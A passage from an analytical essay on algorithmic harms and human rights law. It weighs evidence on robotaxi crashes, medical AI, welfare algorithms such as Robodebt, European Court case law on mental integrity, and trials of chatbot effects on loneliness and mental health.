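One reasonable objection to these numbers is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags in its cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars probably explain part of the fall in injuries, but not most of it.

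Another problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the forms' other fields. In 26 crashes, those fields showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions alone. The descriptions also often omitted that police had attended. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same descriptions, so they may have undercounted Waymo's reportable crashes. Even if they had missed half of them, though, Waymo's rate would still have been more than a third below the human one.

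Critics also ask whether the average driver is the right comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low". Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for them. The nearest substitute is a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which compared insurance claims for Waymo with those for people driving recent car models. Waymo still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

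None of this settles whether driverless cars prevent deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so at that rate one would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be due to chance, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for an effect on deaths.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The test driver was looking at her phone. The board gave the driver's inattention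 as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Under the European Convention, the finding about Arizona would bear directly on the state's duty to regulate.

Crash statistics also leave out dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars over their failure to stop for school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had already recalled the software, but most of the reported incidents happened after it said the fix was in place. The recall filing listed no collisions. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but a software fault can be present in every car in a fleet at once, and a low average crash rate does not justify leaving it uncorrected.

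### Medicine

The best evidence of a benefit in medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI program marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk, then used the score to send it to one radiologist or two.

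Radiologists detected 80.5% of the cancers with the program and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in reading work, which matters because radiology is short of staff.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the trial's standard for "not worse", which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but did not establish an improvement. Gommers and colleagues did not report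 deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure.

Other medical software has done badly once hospitals started using it. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records systems, makes a tool that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alarm setting they examined, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alarms for 18% of all stays. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the tool and not treated promptly by doctors. Epic disputed the methods and later revised the tool. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that its predictions were little better than chance when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The tool had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

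Neither team showed that the tool had killed anyone. Doctors look for sepsis whether or not an alarm sounds, so a missed case causes harm only if they relied on the program or had stopped paying attention to it. A different sepsis tool may well have saved lives. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that death rates at five American hospitals were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors confirmed its alert within three hours. The study was not a randomised trial, and doctors who respond quickly to alerts may be better in other ways.

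A program that is accurate on average can still treat one group worse. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers measured access to extra care and did not count deaths.

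### Home care and insurance

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed, eating and washing, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that the error had affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. In 2018 a state court struck down the system because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

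There is good evidence that the program wrongly deprived people of care. Dobbs and others described missed meals, sores and long periods alone, which are serious harms to physical integrity. But no one appears to have compared deaths or hospital admissions before and after the change, so its effect on survival is unknown.

The evidence on private insurance is weaker. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. It estimates how long older patients will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. According to the complaint, the company stopped paying for Gene Lokken's nursing home care after about 19 days. He was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family then spent roughly $150,000 on his care before he died the following year. The plaintiffs allege that staff had to follow the program's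 predictions and that patients who appealed won over 90% of the time.

That last figure does not mean the program was wrong 90% of the time, because very few patients appealed and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so. UnitedHealth says that the program only guides staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the contract claims to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had raised its refusal rate for care after hospital from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as it automated more of the process. The timing is suspicious, but refusals could have risen for other reasons, and a refusal is not necessarily an error.

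### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, shows how much harm a very simple program can do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the problem to "income averaging". The government divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

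This goes wrong whenever somebody's income is uneven. A student might earn A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, then claim benefits for six months while earning nothing. Spread over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have had undeclared income while on benefits, although she reported her income correctly. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for the commission, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about this mistake in 2017 and had found it hard to believe that the government was making it.

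People who got a letter had 28 days to confirm or correct their income. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so doing so could mean finding payslips several years old.

The scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, after a federal court had ruled the scheme unlawful. The scheme cost the government a net A$565.2 million, according to Eureka Street.

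A widely shared claim that Robodebt killed more than 2,000 people is false. McCutchan's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* traces the claim to an official answer to a senator. Of the 925,000 people who received a first letter about their income, 2,030 died between July 2016 and October 2018. The agency did not record why, and many people in a group that large would have died anyway. Jane Pirkis, who directs a mental health research centre in Melbourne, pointed out that all of Australia had about 6,500 suicides in that period, and Robodebt was unlikely to have caused nearly a third of them.

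The commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides, as BBC's *Robodebt* reported, and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Rhys Cauzzo, one of those who died, killed himself in 2017 after receiving a demand for more than A$17,000. His mother, Jennifer Miller, testified that the debt had worsened his existing mental health conditions and that he had told her he felt suicidal, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times. The debt collectors who pursued him had a government-approved script demanding full payment the same day.

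The commission relied on relatives' testimony and records of individual cases, and wrote of people who died "because of the despair the Scheme caused them". It could not estimate the total number of deaths and doubted that anyone could collect reliable figures. The evidence makes it likely that the scheme contributed to Cauzzo's death, but because suicide usually has several causes, it cannot show that he would have lived if he had never received the letter.

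For the right to life, how officials responded to the deaths may matter as much as the original error. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the deaths prompted neither of the responsible departments to review the scheme as a whole, and that the minister, Alan Tudge, ordered no review although he knew of two possibly related deaths. Australia is not bound by the European Convention but is a party to the UN civil rights covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 treats life-ending harm as a deprivation of life if it was foreseeable and preventable, even if nobody intended it. The first death might not have met that description, but once officials knew of deaths and still had no lawful basis for the debts, it would have been much harder to call another death unforeseeable.

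### Why nobody has a reliable total

Existing data are not good enough to add up the deaths that algorithmic systems cause and prevent. Collections such as the AI Incident Database depend largely on news reports, so they include a robotaxi crash that somebody filmed but leave out a medical program's error that the patient's doctor never noticed. Even compulsory reports can mislead. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. The company later admitted to filing a report with NHTSA that omitted the dragging.

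A count of incidents also means little without a measure of use. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the number of self-driving car incidents in the database rose very slightly over time, while the rate per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The calculated rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles can't be fairly compared with the similar human crash rate, because the incidents include near misses and come from several states, while the mileage comes only from California.

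Outside driving, a person usually decides how to act on a program's output before anyone is harmed. A Spanish police officer can raise a VioGén risk score, a doctor can ignore a sepsis alarm, and an insurer's medical director signs the refusal of coverage. When someone dies, investigators can reasonably blame the person who made the decision, the program, or the employer who allowed four minutes per case, so the number of deaths attributed to algorithms depends on which they choose.

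Lives saved are even harder to record, because the people saved can't be identified. If AI-supported screening does prevent deaths from breast cancer, the effect will appear only as a difference between two groups in a study, and no woman will know that it saved her. The families of people harmed by a system can go to court or speak to journalists, so public debate may exaggerate the harm from cars and scanners. It probably understates the harm in welfare and insurance, where many of the people affected never find out that a program was involved.

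### Could the right to life require a safer algorithm?

A government that declines to use a program shown to save lives may be allowing deaths it could prevent. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on whether this could violate Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but there is a serious argument that it could.

The duty to protect life covers failures to act, and the tests for it do not favour human methods over software. Current practice also harms people. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state road safety offices (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record that kills" tens of thousands. Waymo cites a model by the research institute RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer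 than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, which depends on assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. But the basic point that waiting also leads to deaths is sound.

The case law is less encouraging. In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), cancer patients who had run out of conventional treatments wanted an experimental drug that the authorities would not allow. The Court found no violation of the right to life under Article 2, because Bulgaria had rules on access to unauthorised medicines and Article 2 did not require those rules to take a particular form. A member of the public who might one day benefit from a safer car has a weaker claim than dying patients who asked for a specific drug, and so has little chance of winning.

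States may choose how they protect life, so a government that wants fewer road deaths can lower speed limits, build separate cycle lanes or catch more drunk drivers instead of licensing robotaxis, and judges are badly placed to decide that robotaxis should have come first. Evidence from one place also may not hold in another. Waymo's record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safe a different company's cars would be on icy Norwegian roads, and each software update changes the product that researchers tested.

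Another objection is that a safer system can kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose driverless cars halved deaths, but a few of the remaining victims were pedestrians whom a human driver would have seen. The state would have chosen the system that killed them. Some lawyers would consider that worse than failing to prevent more ordinary accidents, because the duty not to take life is stricter than the duty to protect it. The objection seems weak when nobody can tell in advance who will gain or lose, since everyone's risk is then lower. It is much stronger when the losers are predictable, as the Black patients in Obermeyer's study were.

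Whether a court would accept the duty depends on what it would demand. No court is likely to read Article 2 as requiring states to make people give up driving, because that would interfere so heavily with private life. A duty to permit driverless cars is slightly more plausible, but it runs into the problem in *Hristozov*. The duty is most plausible for a service that the state runs itself. Suppose a health ministry knew that a screening program cost little and had reduced deaths in several good trials, but rejected it without giving a reason. The *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes* rule would still be an obstacle, because it concerns the denial of emergency treatment. In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), however, the Court said that Article 2 may be engaged where a state endangers someone's life by denying health care that it has undertaken to provide to the population generally. A patient could rely on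 that if her region refused a tool that the rest of the country had.

The Swedish breast-screening trial has not shown fewer deaths, so for now the right to life more plausibly requires a health ministry to examine such evidence and explain its decision than to buy the program.

Legislators sometimes go further than judges. The European Union decided that software should override a driver who fails to brake, and has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024. Waymo estimates that the technology prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead.

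## What does the right to physical and mental integrity protect?

The right to physical and mental integrity applies even when a person's life is not in danger. This matters because most people harmed by algorithmic systems survive. The right to life gave little protection to the disabled people in Arkansas who lost hours of home care, for example, because few of them could show that their lives were in danger.

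Judges have defined what the right to physical integrity protects in some detail, but the protection of mental integrity, which matters more for chatbots and social media, is much less settled.

### Where the right is found

Article 3 of the EU Charter states the right most plainly: "Everyone has the right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity." The article also sets rules for medicine and biology, including informed consent and a ban on reproductive cloning, but it has no comparable rules for the mind.

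Article 5 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most Latin American states, protects "physical, mental, and moral integrity". The Inter-American Court has protected mental integrity in its own right. In *Blake v. Guatemala* (1998), it found that Guatemala had violated the integrity of a murdered journalist's relatives, who had suffered for years while officials concealed what had happened to him.

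Article 17 of the UN disability convention gives disabled people this protection "on an equal basis with others". The committee that monitors the convention has applied the article mainly against treatment and sterilisation without consent. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* that none of these treaties explains what mental integrity is.

The European Court of Human Rights derives the right from Article 3 of the European Convention, on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and Article 8, on private life. It first did so under Article 8 in *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), after a man sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability. The attacker was a private individual, but the state was at fault because Dutch criminal law gave her no effective protection. A complaint about an AI company would usually also be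 that the state's law failed to protect someone from a private party.

According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025), the Court uses the terms "mental", "psychological" and "moral" integrity interchangeably.

### The body

Even very slight deliberate interference with the body engages the right to physical integrity. Ligthart cites a case about a cheek swab, which takes seconds and does not hurt. Taking one without valid consent still interferes with private life, although the state may be able to justify it. The same applies to medical treatment, however minor. In June 2026, the Court described childbirth as a matter of "physical and moral integrity" in *C.P. v. Spain*, a case about forced intervention, according to Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the Court's judgments.

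In hospitals, Article 8 extends the state's duties under Article 2 to injuries that do not threaten life. If a program miscalculates a dose and the error damages a patient's kidneys, the state must give the patient a way to claim for negligence.

The Court treats accidents outside hospitals very differently. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), a driver was severely injured in a crash. The Grand Chamber held that Article 3 did not apply, because a negligent accident is not "treatment" to which anyone has subjected the victim. Article 8 did not apply either, because the man had chosen to drive on a public road, traffic rules limited the risk, and nobody had meant to hurt him. The Court instead examined his case under the right to life, since his injuries could have killed him.

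If a driverless car broke a pedestrian's leg but never put her life in danger, she would probably have no claim under the Convention. She might have one if the Court decided that driverless cars are dangerous by their very nature, because Article 2 can then apply even without life-threatening injuries.

In two Lithuanian cases shortly before the judgment, the Court had applied Article 3 to accidental injuries simply because they were so serious. Strasbourg Observers (2019) and Judge Kūris, in his dissent, found it unclear why the Court now looked for intention. This objection is especially strong for software, whose makers seldom intend to hurt the people it injures. The Court did leave a little room for applying Article 3 without intention by writing that ill-treatment is "in essence, albeit not exclusively" marked by an intention to harm or humiliate, by disrespect for human dignity, or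 by the creation of fear and anguish.

### How bad must it be?

Under both articles, harm counts as an interference only if it reaches a severity threshold, which is high for Article 3. According to *The minimum level of severity test in light of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2024), a note by the Court's staff, judges consider how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects, its purpose and context, and the victim's age, health and vulnerability. In one case, the police made a man sign a prepared statement while his son lay in a coma. The Court found that his anguish did not reach the threshold.

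People held by the police are an exception. Since 2015, any force used against them, even a single slap, violates Article 3 unless their own conduct made it strictly necessary. Social media companies don't hold anyone in custody, so complaints about their products will normally depend on Article 8.

*Bensaid v. the United Kingdom* (2001) is the main authority on mental integrity under Article 8. The United Kingdom wanted to deport a man with schizophrenia to Algeria, where the nearest hospital that could treat him was at least 75 kilometres from his family's village. He feared a relapse into hallucinations that told him to hurt himself and others. The Court called mental health "a crucial part of private life" and mental stability an "indispensable precondition" for enjoying that life. But it added that not every act with a bad effect on someone's integrity is an interference. It ruled against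 him because it found the risk too speculative and he might have relapsed in Britain anyway.

Later cases, many of them listed in the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 8, show roughly how serious the harm must be for the article to apply. A teacher's insults to a pupil in front of his class were serious enough, as were bullying by colleagues and online abuse by a former husband. A magazine caption that wrongly identified a woman as the mayor's wife caused her some distress, but not enough. In *Denisov v. Ukraine* (2018), a judge's removal from the presidency of his court was also not serious enough, because it had limited effects on his private life.

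It was enough that the insults had disturbed the pupil emotionally and could humiliate him before his classmates. He did not have to prove that he had become ill. English criminal law is stricter, according to *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021). It counts psychological injury as "actual bodily harm" only if the injury is a recognisable psychiatric illness, so fear, distress or panic do not qualify.

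The right to mental integrity does not protect against ordinary annoyance and sadness, because these are part of living among other people. If a friend's blunt remark, a rejected job application or a depressing news report interfered with a human right, the state would have to justify or prevent it.

Persuasion differs slightly because its effects can be large. A good argument may lead someone to change religion or end a marriage. Persuasion remains lawful partly because listeners can consider and reject an argument, and partly because speakers have a right to free expression. Douglas and Forsberg compare it with telling a disgusting story that makes someone retch. Causing the same reaction by spiking a drink would infringe bodily integrity, so the method matters as well as the effect.

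Ligthart criticizes the Court's threshold of "sufficiently adverse" effects as vague. It is unclear whether making someone calmer or more attentive against their will would count as adverse. The cheek swab would not meet this threshold if judges applied it to the body in the same way, so in practice the law protects the body from harmless interference but may not protect the mind from it.

### Three accounts of mental integrity

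Philosophers and lawyers have proposed definitions that would clarify the right to mental integrity. Most were thinking of brain implants and magnetic stimulation, but their definitions can also be tested on a more common technology.

Ella is a hypothetical fifteen-year-old whose boyfriend has just left her. Her video app measures how long she watches each clip. She lingers on clips about heartbreak and self-loathing, so the app shows her more of them, and because the feed has no end, she is still scrolling at three in the morning. Nobody at the company knows she exists or wants to harm her.

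On one account, the right to mental integrity protects **mental health**. *Bensaid* leans this way, as do Ienca and Andorno (2017) in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. On this account, the feed violates Ella's integrity if it makes her ill or worsens an existing illness, but not if she is only tired and miserable for a week.

The advantage is that doctors can diagnose an illness and courts are used to medical evidence, but it is difficult to prove what caused the illness. Britain could argue that Mr Bensaid might relapse wherever he lived, and the company could argue that Ella was unhappy before she opened the app. Clinical research has to establish whether feeds cause illness in general, and even a clear average effect would not prove that the app made Ella ill.

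Ienca and Andorno's own test would exclude Ella because a feed reaches her through her eyes and ears. The test requires direct manipulation of the signals in a person's brain, as well as harm and a lack of consent. Their examples include a criminal who hijacks a brain-controlled wheelchair. Ligthart objects that Ienca and Andorno do not explain why only direct interference should count, or why there must be harm.

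On another account, the right protects **control over one's own mind**. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 for a right to "mental self-determination", which would forbid severe interference with someone's mind by undermining their mental control or "exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". The last phrase fits Ella's evening fairly well, since the software identified what she was vulnerable to and used it to keep her watching. On this account, it would not matter that she felt fine by the weekend.

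But people have less control over their minds than the word suggests. Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, doubt that a right to complete mastery of one's thoughts makes sense, because thoughts and desires mostly arise unbidden. A weaker right to be free from interference avoids that problem, but it requires a way to distinguish interference from everything else that holds our attention. For example, a good thriller might also have kept Ella up until three. The best evidence that she had lost control would be that she had tried and failed to stop, for example by setting a time limit and overriding it night after night.

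The remaining account rules out certain **means of influence**, whatever their effect. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, the philosopher Ratoff defines the right as one to form attitudes in the light of reasons. Influencing someone with drugs or subliminal images violates this right, but persuading them with arguments does not. Applying this account to the feed would mean examining its design, with little need to consider Ella herself. One would ask whether the feed has a natural stopping point, whether it gives rewards at random, as a slot machine does, and whether it infers that a user is distressed and selects clips accordingly. The answers would be the same for a boy who used the app that evening and put it down after five minutes.

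This account is the most useful for a regulator, who could act before anyone became ill, but it risks covering far too much. Douglas and Forsberg say that "bottomless newsfeeds" might infringe a right to mental integrity, and that a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level might too. Film music also moves people without giving them reasons, so the account might cover that as well.

Zohny and colleagues would narrow the idea to methods that bypass a person's reasoning and reliably alienate her from her own mental states. They meant this for neurotechnologies, and it gives an odd result when applied to a feed. The feed might qualify if Ella looked back the next day and did not recognise the gloom as hers, but it would not if she felt that the clips had put her feelings into words, even though she might be in more danger in the second case.

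Ligthart proposes counting any *significant* interference with the mind, and considering harm and directness only when deciding whether the interference was justified. An advantage is that judges already apply Article 8 this way, first asking whether there was an interference and then whether there was a good reason for it. However, "significant" may turn out to be as vague as "sufficiently adverse".

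The Court has not adopted any of these definitions. Its decisions on bullying and insults are broader than the mental health account, since the victims did not have to be ill. But those cases all involved one person mistreating another, which is harder to find in software that treats Ella the same way it treats millions of others.

### Is manipulation that causes no illness a violation?

The best argument that mental integrity can be a separate right from physical integrity comes from comparing two cases. Douglas and Forsberg imagine a barista who thinks a customer looks sad and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second case, she slips another customer a drug for his asthma. Both men benefit, and the drugs interfere with their bodies to about the same degree. Most people would probably agree with Douglas and Forsberg that the antidepressant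 is the worse intrusion, or at least wrong in an additional way, and the obvious explanation is that it changed what the man felt.

If interfering with someone's mind can be wrong even when it does no harm, a feed that steers someone's mood for profit might be wrong too. The comparison is imperfect, because the customer did not know about the drug, whereas Ella can see every clip, though she cannot see why the software chose it.

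*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (Muller, 2020), a report commissioned by CAHAI, interpreted existing law broadly. Muller wrote that facial recognition intrudes on psychological integrity even if the system deletes the image at once, and that using personal data to nudge people affects their moral integrity. She did not discuss the severity threshold, though, and a single nudge to buy a pair of shoes would surely not meet it. She classed feeds designed to keep people on a platform as a freedom of expression problem, affecting the right to receive information.

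Freedom of thought, in Article 9 of the European Convention, is a possible alternative. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre argues that it includes a right not to have one's thoughts or opinions manipulated. This right would be absolute, because states may limit the expression of a belief but not the freedom to hold one. Judges are likely to reserve it for extreme cases such as indoctrination, because no government could comply if every manipulative advertisement violated it.

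Under Article 8 as it stands, manipulation that causes no illness could probably be a violation if it was serious and sustained, and more easily if the target was a child. The clearest case would be a secret government programme to alter citizens' moods, because the state would be breaching its negative obligation not to interfere. In Ella's case, the state has only a positive obligation to maintain an adequate legal framework. The Court has accepted that a civil claim can be a sufficient remedy for less serious interference between private parties. A country that let her family sue, or had a regulator with power over such app designs, would have a good defence even if the app had manipulated her.

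Legislators have also been cautious. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban therefore combines the means account with a harm requirement, and does not cover manipulation that only wastes a few hours of someone's time.

### Would new "neurorights" help?

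Ienca and Andorno proposed four rights relating to brain technology: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Chile took up the idea early, with a bill that its Senate approved in December 2020. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* quotes the bill, which aimed to protect "the physical and mental integrity of individuals" through the privacy of neural data and freedom of decision. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it.

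Ligthart prefers to specify the existing right. The UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee also leans towards this approach, and has recommended that the UN treaty bodies write new general comments on the protection of the mind. This approach seems better for algorithmic systems, because a new right to mental integrity would need the same decisions about harm, control and means. Until somebody made them, the new wording would be no clearer than the EU Charter's.

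Neurorights also tend to miss the most common case, in which a person, like Ella, has no headset or implant. UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025, but it does not bind them, and it mainly covers technology that measures or alters the nervous system. It would help Ella mainly if governments had the same concern about software that infers people's mental states from their phone use.

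### The right to health, and what is left over

The right to health looks like a more natural basis for protecting wellbeing. Article 12 of the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". This right is wider than the right to integrity because it concerns the conditions that keep a population healthy, so nobody has to identify an individual victim like Ella, and because it requires states to act on causes of illness before people fall ill. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in its General Comment 14 (2000) that a state can violate the right by failing to discourage the marketing and consumption of tobacco. If research established that certain feeds were damaging teenagers' health, the same reasoning would support rules on how companies design them.

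The right to health is hard to enforce. States need only realise it progressively, within their resources, and far fewer people can complain about it to an international body. The European Convention contains no right to health, as the Court repeated in *Tănase*, so a family that wants a binding judgment from the Court must present damage to health as damage to life or integrity.

Even the right to health does not guarantee wellbeing. The World Health Organization's constitution defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", but the states that drafted Article 12 chose not to adopt that definition. Under General Comment 14, the right to health is not a right to be healthy. The European Court does name wellbeing among the values behind Article 8. In a 2024 climate judgment, it extended protection to people's "well-being and quality of life", but only against serious adverse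 effects.

No right covers the milder losses. A person may be a little lonelier than she would otherwise be, read fewer books, or find her friends less interesting than her chatbot, but none of this is an illness or a serious interference with her mind. Such losses can still be large in total. If an app took 40 minutes a day from each of ten million people who would rather have spent the time on something else, they would lose about 6.7 million hours a day, yet probably none of them could show a violation. Under human rights law, a violation depends on what happened to each person, so small harms do not become a violation however many people suffer them.

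Part of this gap is justified. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and Stoyanova's warning about state control of private life would apply to any general duty to secure wellbeing. Parliaments can still regulate an app that wastes people's time, for instance through consumer law, without first finding a human rights violation, provided that they respect the rights of the company and its users. But the primer's demand that AI systems must not "adversely impact human wellbeing" goes further than the rights listed beside it, and for these smaller losses it has no legal force unless a legislature gives it some.

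## Do chatbots and recommendation systems damage mental health?

Mr Bensaid lost his case in Strasbourg partly because the judges found the danger to his mental health too speculative. Anyone who complains about a chatbot or a social media feed will face the same objection unless research shows that such systems cause harm.

The public debate often conflates three claims: that these systems seriously harm some people, that they harm the average user, and that a different design would have prevented the harm. A few well-documented cases can make it likely that the systems seriously harm some people. To measure an effect on the average user, researchers have to compare similar groups, ideally in a randomised trial, where chance decides who uses the system. To show that a different design would have helped, they have to test one design against another.

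### The average chatbot user

Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion, an app that simulates a friend or partner, helped about as much as talking to another person.

Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion chatbot or word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The trial had only 183 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

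In a much larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's friendliness affects its users. They adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the friendlier versions became more attached, and their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Their emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was no different from that of people with the colder versions. The uncertainty range for this comparison ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a very small average effect of friendliness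 over a month.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help, so the chatbot may have been replacing small everyday conversations. The result is fairly fragile because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

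Evidence on heavy use is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomised the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but they let participants decide how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who spends every evening with a companion app.

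For the average adult, a few weeks of light use seems to have little or no effect on mental illness and may slightly increase loneliness. Nobody has good trial evidence on teenagers or on years of use.

### Chatbots designed as therapy

Chatbots that researchers designed for treatment have done better. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a test of Therabot in 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the improvement may have come from receiving attention and expecting to get better.

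In a more demanding trial, distressed university students who used an AI chatbot for 12 weeks had lower anxiety than students in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies of chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

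These results are a good reason not to treat every emotional conversation with a machine as dangerous, but they are weak evidence about general chatbots, which have no treatment plan and usually no clinician checking the conversations.

### Do AI friends make young people lonely?

In November 2026 Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, with 15,925 participants (Век, *Исследование*, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

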